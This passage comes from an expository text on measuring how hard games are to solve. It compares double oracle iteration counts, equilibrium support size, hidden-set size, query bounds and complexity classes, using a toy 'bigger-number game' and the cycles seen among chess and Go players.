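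This doesn't contradict the spinning top, which predicts few cycles among elite players. The methods also measure different things. Three players who each beat the next 51 percent of the time form a cycle that Nash clustering counts in full, but it contributes little to the largest component of the table. The results suggest a problem for the cycle counts, since chess looked fully transitive only once each pair had played many games. With few games per pair, chance can produce false cycles. By contrast, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues against ranking players by a single rating, citing cycles among Go programs and the human chess data.

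### Which question each measure answers

The bigger-number game with $2^k$ numbers separates the measures clearly:

| Measure | Question it answers | Result for the bigger-number game |
|---|---|---|
| Double oracle iterations | How many rounds of best responses does this run take? | from 1 to $2^k$, depending on the start |
| Smallest equilibrium support | How many pure strategies must a player mix to play perfectly? | 1 |
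| Size of the hidden set | How many strategies are better than all the rest against every opponent? | $2^k$ |
| Worst-case best-response queries | How much work could any method based on best responses need on some game of this size? | no value for a single game; about $2^{k/2}$ time over all tables of this size |
| Complexity class | How fast does the work grow with the length of the rules, in the worst case? | no value for a single game; at least PSPACE-hard for games with hidden states |
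| Widest Nash cluster | How many opponents must a learner with limited memory keep? | 1 |

The size of the smallest support doesn't measure how hard an equilibrium is to find. A player who needs only one strategy may still have to search through a billion to find it. A large support doesn't always make a game hard either. In the guess-the-string game, a player can mix over a large support just by tossing coins.

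Buzaglo and colleagues look for learning methods whose number of steps grows with the size of the hidden set and only logarithmically with the full number of strategies. The size of this set is a sensible measure of difficulty when most strategies are nonsense. But in the eight-number game, the hidden set has to include all eight numbers. Against 7, the number 7 earns the most, so it must be in the set. Against 5, the number 6 earns more than 7, so 6 must be in it too. And against 7, the number 6 earns the least, so all the other numbers must be in the set as well.

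Query bounds and complexity classes describe families of games. For any single game, a program could store the answer and print it, so its worst-case difficulty is trivial. Hazan and Koren's bound holds because the method starts without information about which of many possible tables it has been given. The complexity class of a family also depends on how its games are described, while the double oracle count does not. For example, a linear program can solve the bigger-number game in time polynomial in the size of its table. The 88-state version belongs to a family that contains PSPACE-complete planning problems, even though anyone can solve this game by naming the highest number.

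A researcher can also use the iteration count to describe a family of games by measuring the count at several game sizes, as McMahan and colleagues did with their grids, and keeping the starting strategies, tie-breaking rule and tolerance the same.
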